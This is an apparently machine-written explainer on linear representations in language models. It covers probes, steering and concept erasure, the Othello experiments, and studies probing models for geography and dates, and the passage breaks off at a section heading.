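# Linear representations of space, time and truth in language models

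## Directions, probes and interventions in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can recover some abstract properties from these lists, such as the latitude of a city or whether a sentence is true, by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A property that can be recovered this way has a linear representation in the model.

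Linear representations are a central topic in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, partly because a property represented along a straight line would be easy to monitor and perhaps easy to change. For most of the findings, it is uncertain whether a formula that works on one kind of text will work on another, and whether the model uses the property it represents.

### From text to activations

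A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers called an embedding. This list reflects little more than the token itself, so "bank" gets much the same numbers whether it means a riverbank or a financial bank. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part that works on each token separately. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that attention lets nearby words like "mud" and "fish" shift the numbers for "bank" towards the riverbank sense. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a score for every possible next token.

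Each layer computes something from the current list of numbers and adds the result back to the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

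Here, an activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model therefore produces 400 activations, and researchers have to choose which ones to study. Many experiments use the last token's activations, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole text.

### Properties as directions

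An activation with two entries can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and the same geometry applies to one with 4,096 entries, which is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. If the direction has length 1, multiplying its entries by the matching entries of an activation and adding the products gives the projection, which is how far the activation extends along that direction.

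If a direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Adding the direction to the activation once gives (2.6, 1.8), and the projection rises to 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3.0. If this direction represented how far north a place is, the second activation would represent a more northerly place than the first. Adding (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the direction, to the original activation instead gives (1.2, 1.6), and the projection is still 2.0. So a model could in principle change one property without changing another, provided that their directions are at right angles.

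This idea predates the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors inside a simpler kind of language model and found that a relationship between words tends to have its own constant offset, even though nobody had built it in. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen", so king − man + woman is very close to queen. In a companion paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) tested this arithmetic on 19,544 questions, such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". They computed biggest − big + small and took the nearest word as the answer. In a comparison of models trained on the same data, their skip-gram vectors got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar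 exactly right.

Those scores are impressive for arithmetic on word lists, but the search excluded the question's own words, which might otherwise have been the nearest. The regularity is also less consistent than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reportedly answered 75% of analogy questions correctly, but less than 30% on a larger and more varied set.

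The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture from single words to the internal states of whole networks. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a property as a direction, and the projection of an activation on that direction gives the strength of the property. A related idea, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as a formula, is that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. The hypothesis has several formal versions, which are not all equivalent.

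If the linear representation hypothesis is that all the properties a network uses lie along lines, it is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If the hypothesis is that at least some properties do, it is hard to see what could refute it, since a defender can always reply that any property that fails was not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name its model, layer, property and data. That seems right, and it means that the evidence consists of many local results.

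### Abstract properties and surface features

Whether a sentence contains "not" or ends in "China" is a surface feature that a text search can detect. A model gets a direction for it with almost no computation, from the embedding of the word. Truth takes more computation. "Guangzhou is in China" and "Lagos is in China" have the same grammar and last word, and nothing about the token "Lagos" marks a sentence as false. To separate the two, a network has to combine the city and the country with information it learned in training.

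The spatial relation or order of events that a sentence describes depends on how its words are combined, not only on which words it contains. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is right of the cup" describe the same arrangement, while "the plate is left of the cup" uses the words of the first sentence to describe the opposite one. A direction that tracked the arrangement would have to group the first two sentences together and separate them from the third. If a researcher finds such a direction, the model's layers have computed something beyond which words are present.

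Surface features are often correlated with abstract ones. Suppose that most of the true sentences in a dataset happen to end in "China". A direction that only detects "China" will then look like a direction for truth, and further testing on similar sentences will not reveal the mistake.

### Linear probes

The standard tool for finding directions is the linear probe, a linear formula fitted to predict a property from activations. When the property is a number, the probe's estimate is w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The weights define a direction, and the estimate rises and falls with the activation's projection onto it.

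Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to predict coordinates and dates from names. They used ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. They then tested each probe on names they had not used to fit it.

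The usual score for a probe that predicts a number is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe predicts. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the true values from their average. If the true years are 1900, 1950 and 2000 and the probe's estimates are 1910, 1950 and 1990, the squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average to 5,000, so R² is 0.96. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

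For a yes-or-no label, such as true or false, the same weighted sum gives a score, and a threshold turns it into an answer. Logistic regression fits the weights to the labels, while the difference-of-means method uses the direction from the average activation of one class to that of the other. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates the classes perfectly but in reverse, with every false item scoring above every true one.

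### Containing and using

A probe's good score is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the probe can memorise its training examples. The models in Gurnee and Tegmark's study have activations of 4,096 to 8,192 entries, and a linear probe has a weight for each. With that many weights, it can fit a few thousand examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Testing on fresh examples exposes this memorisation, but a probe can also go wrong in less obvious ways.

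Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could predict latitude well even if the model did not represent it. Suppose a model has a separate direction for membership of each country but does not represent where countries lie. A probe for latitude could add up those directions, weighting each by the country's latitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would score well on new cities, but all the geometry would have come from the labels that the researchers supplied.

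The main reason for keeping probes simple is the concern that a large probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang suggested this in 2019, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists it among the standing objections to larger probes. A linear probe has less capacity to learn the task, but it can still find information in the activation that the model never uses.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect a property that a network had no reason to use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They then fitted probes to predict the tense of new sentences from the networks' sentence vectors. The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes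 were only slightly more accurate, at 80% to 83%, on comparison networks trained on the same number of pairs of mixed tense.

Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When networks trained on the full data started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 63%. The networks were also small and of types that predate the transformer, and the probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer. Even with these caveats, a probe's ability to read information doesn't show that the model uses it. If anything, the residual stream makes the problem worse, since information stays in it by default. When a model reaches the word "Paris", its activation also has to support any continuation, so it may well hold facts that are irrelevant to the current sentence.

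### Intervening on activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation and observing the output. There are three common ways to do this.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while the model runs. In the two-dimensional example, steering moves the activation from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8). Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set the direction's strength to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, its answer was that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

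Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from a different input. It can replace only the projection onto a direction. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0 onto the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). If the other input has a projection of 5.0, adding three times the direction gives (3.8, 3.4), which matches the other input along the direction and is otherwise unchanged. Patching has the advantage of using a value that the model actually produces.

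Concept erasure changes activations so that no linear probe can recover a property from them. The simplest method is to subtract the activation's projection onto the property's direction. For example, if the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto that direction is 0. A probe may still recover the property, because other directions can also contain information about it.

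The direction that best reads a property need not be the one that best changes it, although steering with a probe's weights sometimes works. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the mathematical reason, which a change of units illustrates. Suppose someone multiplies the first entry of every activation by ten and adjusts the later layers so that the model behaves exactly as before. The first entry of the step from one class to the other becomes ten times larger, while the probe's first weight must become ten times smaller to give the same reading. The two vectors may have pointed the same way before the change, but they no longer do.

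Any proposed direction therefore faces three questions:

- Can a probe read the property from activations?
- Does the reading transfer, that is, does the probe still work on a kind of material that it was not fitted on?
- Does moving activations along the direction change the model's output in the way that the property predicts?

A direction can pass one of these tests without passing another. In the experiment above, a probe could read tense, even though tense could not have mattered to the task. A direction that works across many kinds of material is called domain-general, and one that works within a single kind is called domain-specific. A domain-specific direction may still affect the model's output within that domain.

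### The Othello experiments

The work that did most to revive interest in these questions was *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small transformer on the board game Othello rather than on ordinary language. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any enemy discs they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no boards or rules. Each move was a token such as "E3", with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a network trained on games that began with just three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

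Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by fitting probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Whether a square is occupied is close to a surface feature, since it depends on whether the square's token has appeared. Its colour is abstract, because later moves flip discs. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not far below the 27% to 29% error of the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The natural conclusion was that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

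Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the second half of that conclusion by labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99% accuracy by the middle layers of the same network, where linear probes for the two colours had reached only about 75%. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so finding a disc's colour requires combining its "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. A linear probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher picked the wrong description of the property.

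Both teams also intervened. Li and colleagues adjusted activations until their probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors, counting both wrong moves included and right moves left out, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction to the residual stream at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The board directions therefore clearly passed both the reading test and the intervention test. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these models also recover the board layout.

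Othello is an easier setting to study than ordinary text. The moves fully determine the board, and every game in the random training set obeys the rules, which is not true of the statements in ordinary text. Even here, whether the network uses its board representation has no simple yes-or-no answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Edits to the board representation still changed its moves in those positions. They guess that the network has several routes to an answer and that the board directions feed only some of them.

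## Reading places and dates from the names of entities

In ordinary text, places and dates come close to a game board that researchers can check square by square. Every city has a known latitude and longitude, and many famous people of the past have a known year of death. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used such facts to look for maps and timelines inside language models. Much of the later work on the subject reuses their data or disputes their interpretation of it.

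### Six lists of names

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* uses three lists of places and three lists of dated items. The world list came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and includes cities, natural features and buildings. It leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model had little chance to learn about them. The New York list has schools, churches, bridges and public housing, many of them obscure. One dated list has historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, another has songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the third has *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

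They ran each name through a model and saved the activation at its last token after every layer. They then found the probe's weights by ridge regression:

W = argmin ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is the activation for one name, and the matching row of Y is its true coordinates or date. "Argmin" means the W that minimizes the bracket, which adds the squared errors to the penalty on large weights. λ sets the size of that penalty. The right-hand side, where I is the identity matrix, gives this W in a single calculation for a given λ. For places, W has two columns, one for latitude and one for longitude.

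Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by each creator together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe trained on one Queen song could date another from the word "Queen" alone.

The table gives R² on the test names for activations taken 60% of the way through Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

| List | Names | Property | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
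|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It scored at most 0.015 higher than the linear formula, and it scored lower on three of the six lists. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent place and time linearly, or at least that a linear formula can decode them.

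*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result for two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Nonlinear probes consistently located cities more accurately than linear ones, especially in GPT-Neo. Part of the gap may come from how longitude is numbered. Fiji lies at about 178° east and Samoa at about 172° west, so they are 10 degrees apart on the globe but 350 degrees apart as numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot wrap around, and squared error penalises any probe for treating the two as neighbours. When Chen and colleagues instead measured errors by distance over the globe, their map from GPT-Neo separated countries that had previously run together, such as China and Japan.

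### Layers, model size and prompts

In every family of models that Gurnee and Tegmark tested, R² rose smoothly over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, especially on more obscure material. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama-2, R² rose only from 0.881 to 0.911 for places around the world, but from 0.219 to 0.359 for places in New York and from 0.564 to 0.746 for headlines. The Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did markedly worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because they were trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's 2 trillion.

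Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference to the scores, so the information is apparently present even without a question about it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, and writing the name in capitals lowered them by less. For headlines, the scores improved when the probe was applied to the model's activations at a full stop added after the last word, perhaps because models collect information about a sentence's content at its full stop.

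### A map or a list of countries

These results don't show that the model has a map. As the previous section explained, if the model stores only which country each place belongs to, the probe can learn where the countries are from its own training data.

Suppose a model's activations have one entry for each of three countries, so that every French city has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Kenyan city (0, 1, 0) and every Norwegian city (0, 0, 1). A latitude probe fitted on a sample of cities would have weights of about 46, 0 and 65, the typical latitudes of the three countries. It would then estimate 46 for Marseille (43 degrees north) and Lille (51), 0 for Nairobi (−1) and Mombasa (−4), and 65 for Oslo (60) and Tromsø (70). The squared errors add up to 101 and the squared distances from the average latitude to about 4,974, so R² is 0.98. The probe reaches this score even though the activations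 only identify each city's country, because the latitude labels used to fit it supply the information that Norway is north of France.

The real data resemble the toy example. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that a predictor given only each place's country would get an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, which is better than any of the Llama-2 probes. For historical figures, a predictor given only the century of death would get an R² that rounds to 1.00. A high R² on randomly chosen test names therefore doesn't show whether a model has a map or only a list of countries.

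Leaving out whole countries is a better test. If the toy probe is fitted without any Norwegian cities, no data determine the third weight. The probe places Oslo near the average latitude of the other two countries, about 23 degrees north, level with the Sahara. If the model had a latitude direction, a probe fitted on France and Kenya would still place Oslo north of Marseille.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six lists, leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They scored it by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a city's true location than the city's own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike an error in kilometres, proximity error reflects that a 500 km miss matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

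They also tested a related worry, that a model might have one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes, which a probe could simply add together. For this they left out whole types of entity. The results for Llama-2-70B were as follows:

| List | Block left out | Error, block included | Error, block left out | Error, entity type included | Error, entity type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
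| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but it stayed far below 0.5. The predictions for a missing country tended to lie in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

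They also concede that it does not answer one version of the objection. A model might have membership features at several levels, such as "Norway", "Nordic" and "European". A probe fitted on Sweden and Denmark would then attach a high latitude to "Nordic" and put Oslo in roughly the right place, even though the model again had no map.

The probes mostly generalized to new types of entity. The main exception was entertainment, where the predictions still ranked entities well. This would happen if a probe fitted on songs and films put books in about the right order but dated them all too early or too late.

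### Leaving out continents

Barenholtz tested probes on Llama-2-7B with the neighbours removed as well. His probes first reproduced the published results closely, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates compared with the original 0.88. He then left out each of five continents in turn. R² fell from 0.89 on random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average. For places in the Americas, the median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees out of a possible 180.

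The results for time were similar. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out one at a time. The median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, which had data on both sides, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. In the 2023 test, leaving out a single century worsened the predictions only slightly, but that result is less impressive given that almost every century in the test had data from the centuries on both sides.

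These failures are evidence against the simplest view, in which latitude and longitude are two straight directions that any large sample of places would reveal. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of map. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), language models represent geographic maps as curved sheets, and a linear formula fitted to one part of a curved sheet will give wrong locations elsewhere. It is also possible that a global direction exists but the probe didn't use it, because regional cues predicted locations on the four remaining continents just as well.

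Barenholtz's own results also rule out the pure country-list reading. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, which cut R² to 0.01 or less. This would leave nothing in the toy model, but in Llama-2-7B a new probe fitted on the remainder still put places partly in order within their countries. The correlation between predicted and true positions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is none, was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. With the country information still present, the figures had been only 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because the first probe's weights were fitted mainly to get the countries right. For historical figures' years of death, the same procedure gave a correlation within centuries of only 0.13, so any timeline Llama-2-7B has for them is much coarser than its map.

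Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something close to this middle position. They suggest that the model has reference points at several scales and represents a place as a combination of the nearest ones, with more points and finer scales in larger models. Their test on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gives this some support. They fitted probes to each activation's projections on a small number of these components, which left the probes far fewer weights for memorising. As they added components, the rank order of the predictions became accurate well before R² became high. They conclude that the model's spatial and temporal features are prominent enough to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the rest to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and years.

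The first few components, though, mostly separated types of entity, so position was not the largest difference between the names. Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledge that none of these tests show that the model uses the directions. Their experiments on single "space neurons" and "time neurons" test more directly whether it does.

### How much the words give away

Some of the geographic information comes from the words in the names. Barenholtz repeated the world and historical-figure experiments with static word vectors such as GloVe, which give each word the same numbers in every context. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. Probes on Llama-2-7B's token embeddings, averaged over each name before any layer had run, did about as well.

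The cues are often indirect. The names of eastern places have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. The data also contain cruder cues. Gurnee and Tegmark report that their list has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so the word "station" is evidence that a place is in Britain. About a quarter of the world names also included a state or province. The researchers rewrote these in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the state's name would not be the last token, but attention can still bring "Iowa" into the final activation.

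The layers clearly add something, since Llama-2-7B's activations reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Barenholtz argues that much of what they add is working out which entity a name refers to. He tested vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a single fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. On the entities that have such a vector, R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.80 for year of death, against 0.82. Llama-2-7B was much more precise about places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. The comparison also favors the static vectors, because each one is already matched to the correct entity and they are built from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the data.

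Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations between words, but he does not claim that the models lack a world model. His conclusion seems right, though the two overlap. If word associations are enough to locate a city to within a few thousand kilometres, any system that has learned them contains some geographical information. The baseline mainly shows that a good probe score is not enough evidence that the network computed something beyond word associations.

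Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used very few labels in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models return for whole texts, subtracted those of some early State of the Union addresses from those of some late ones, and ranked all the addresses from 1988 to 2019 along the resulting axis. The order was fairly accurate. The labels marked only the two ends, so the order in between cannot have come from them, which answers the worry about probes that learn the geometry from labels. But the same difficulty remains. Speeches from neighbouring years discuss the same wars and laws, so the axis may reflect shared vocabulary.

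### Years written as dates

Unlike a person's year of death, the year in a date is already stated in the digits, so probing dates tests whether the layers turn those digits into a position on an ordered scale. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) wrote the years 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, using three date formats for each, and fitted linear probes to the activations. They also plotted the path that the years traced at different depths of one model, Qwen 3. At the input, the path was tangled in every language. By layer 21, it was nearly straight in English, German and Chinese, but the Hausa years still formed a curved cluster.

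Bhatia and colleagues then compared the probes' R² with the models' accuracy on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Across models, the correlation was 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. In Arabic and Hausa, accuracy depended more on how badly the model's tokeniser broke up the dates. One tokeniser split the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three meaningless pieces.

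The correlations in English and Chinese are suggestive because they link a direction that encodes dates to performance on a task where it should help. But Bhatia and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and better training might produce both a more linear representation of dates and better answers without one causing the other. Some of the accuracy scores are also odd. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 averaged 16.8%, while the 4-billion version averaged 41.5%, which looks more like a problem with the answer format than with dates.

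### Recognising a spatial question

A model can also represent what a question is about without representing the answer. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) generated questions about pairs of electoral wards in British metropolitan districts, such as whether one is west of the other. They fitted linear probes to identify which of seven kinds of question the model was reading: direction, distance, topology (whether one area borders or lies within another) or a combination of these.

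Probes on five of the eight models reached at least 99.95% accuracy on a random split. This was an easy test, because words like "west" and "far" nearly determine the class. On the same five models, probes fitted on some words and tested on others, for example fitted on north and south and tested on east and west, scored 80% to 83%. On questions about a new region, they scored about 76%. Those questions used the same relation words as the training questions, so the drop suggests that the probes had relied partly on the place names.

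The three Mistral models scored only 53% to 58% even on the random split. Radouane and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for abstraction. But a classifier that only detected the relation words should score higher, so how the probe was fitted may partly explain the low scores.

High probe scores did not correspond to knowledge of the wards. Qwen3-1.7B scored 99.98% on the random split but answered only 49% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

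### Maps of single cities

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that seems to contradict the 2023 findings most directly. Chu and colleagues mainly wanted to teach models local geography by fine-tuning them on descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. For comparison, they examined GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B without this training. They gave each model coordinates from a grid over the city, took the activation at the point where its description of the location would begin, and used an algorithm to sort the activations into ten clusters. On a map of Los Angeles, the untuned models' clusters were scattered almost at random, and Chu and colleagues conclude that these models show little coherent spatial organisation.

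This experiment and the 2023 probes measure different things. Its input was a string such as "(34.062403, -118.372775)", so the model had to work out the neighbourhood from digits, whereas the 2023 probes started from a name. The clustering also used no labels, so it followed the largest differences between activations. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, those were differences between types of entity, yet probes still read latitude and longitude well. A probe can therefore read a direction that accounts for too little of the variation to shape ten clusters.

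Chu and colleagues also worked at a far finer scale, with grid cells in Los Angeles measuring about 555 by 527 metres. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 study is New York, where the linear probe's R² was 0.359 for the largest model and 0.219 for the smallest Llama-2. With a whole borough left out, the 70-billion-parameter model's error was 0.433, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The two studies therefore roughly agree at the scale of a single city.

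Chu and colleagues also fit nonlinear probes to coordinates. A poor result from a nonlinear probe is usually stronger evidence of missing information than one from a linear probe, because a nonlinear probe can find more. The evidence is weaker here because the text was a listing description such as "Five-minute walk from the beach", which is true of many addresses. The untuned models gave larger errors than the fine-tuned ones, which shows that training on local descriptions adds local geography. To contradict the 2023 result, a study would have to give untuned models the names of well-known places around the world and find that a linear probe could not locate them.

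## Whether time and place lie along straight lines or curves

A linear probe can predict years accurately even if the years do not lie along a straight line in activation space. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and five years have these activations:

| Year | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (−2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |

The points form a U when plotted. But their first entries are evenly spaced, so the formula 10 × (first entry) + 1980 gives every year exactly, and R² is 1. The probe uses only the first entry, so it would give the same result if the points lay on a straight line.

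The bend allows more functions of the year to be read with a weighted sum of the coordinates. If the years lay in order along a straight line, any weighted sum would rise or fall steadily with the year, so no threshold could separate 1990 from the years on both sides of it. On the U, the weights (2, −1) give −8, −3, 0, 1 and 0. The highest value is for 1990, so a threshold between 0 and 1 separates it from the other years.

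The bend also makes some directions unreliable. The step from 1960 to 1970 is (1, −3). Projections onto it correctly put 1970 above 1960 (−4 against −14) but wrongly put 2000 below 1990 (−10 against −2). A probe fitted only on early years could make this mistake, even though the first entry orders all five years correctly. The previous section raised the same explanation for probes that failed on continents they were not fitted on.

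### Representation manifolds

A representation manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous property varies. If z is the value of the property, such as a year, its contribution to the activation is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Each u is a fixed direction, and each f is a function that gives the distance to move along that direction for a given z. In the toy example, u₁ is (1, 0) and f₁ is the number of decades since 1980, while u₂ is (0, 1) and f₂ is the square of that number. The rest of the activation represents everything else about the text. If d is 1, the manifold lies along a straight line. With more directions, a range of years can form a curve, and a region of the map can form a curved sheet.

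*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that a network would bend a timeline to give later layers more functions of the date to use. A linear formula can recover a date z from a simple arc, but recovering z² and z³ as well requires a curve that extends into further dimensions. The extra dimensions help because much of the computation between layers is linear.

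When the part of each GPT-2-small activation that represents the year was isolated, the years 1900 to 1999 formed a curve that bent through at least three dimensions. Their order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99 by one measure and 0.97 by a stricter one.

### The Manifold Probe

Researchers choose the function that an ordinary probe predicts, usually the year or the latitude itself. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes the Manifold Probe, a two-stage method that also learns which functions to predict.

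The first stage looks for a function f of the property, together with weights w and a constant b, that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

xᵢ is the activation for the i-th item and zᵢ is its true year or location. The first two terms work as in ridge regression, and J(f) penalises functions that bend sharply. Setting f and w to zero would make the expression zero, so the method requires f to have an average of 0 and a mean square of 1. It finds the most predictable function first, and each later function must be uncorrelated with those already found.

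The second stage finds a direction u for each function by regressing the activations on the function's values. The weights w estimate the function's value from an activation, whereas u describes how the activation moves as that value changes. As the first section explained, these two vectors can point in different directions.

Modell applied the method to 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, fitting the probe on half the items and testing it on the other half. At every layer of Llama-2-7B, the most predictable function of the release date was very close to the year itself, so the year was a good target for the 2023 probes. For places, the most predictable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. This is not very surprising, since there is no particular reason for a model to arrange American places by degrees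 north and west.

Modell found further functions that a linear formula could predict on the test items. Any rotation of these functions describes the same manifold, so he rotated the top five for time and the top 32 for space to make each one close to zero over most of its range. The five rotated time functions had a test R² between 0.34 and 0.44, and Modell concludes that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately linearly separable. Many of the space functions picked out individual states.

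The finding about states is more striking, because the probe's labels were only coordinates and didn't mark state borders. The decades are weaker evidence for a separate feature per decade, because this kind of rotation tends to turn any set of smooth functions into humps, and there were five functions for seven decades. The toy example shows that a linear formula can pick out any year on a curve that lies in only two dimensions.

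The method also assumes that everything else about an item is independent of its year or location, which seems doubtful for this data. Suppose the model had a direction for psychedelic rock, which is mostly from the late 1960s. A formula could then predict a hump around 1967 even if the model represented the year as a straight line. So some of the curvature may come from things that correlate with the year. Modell's steering experiments, covered in a later section, suggest that the model does use the time manifold.

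### Weekdays in a circle

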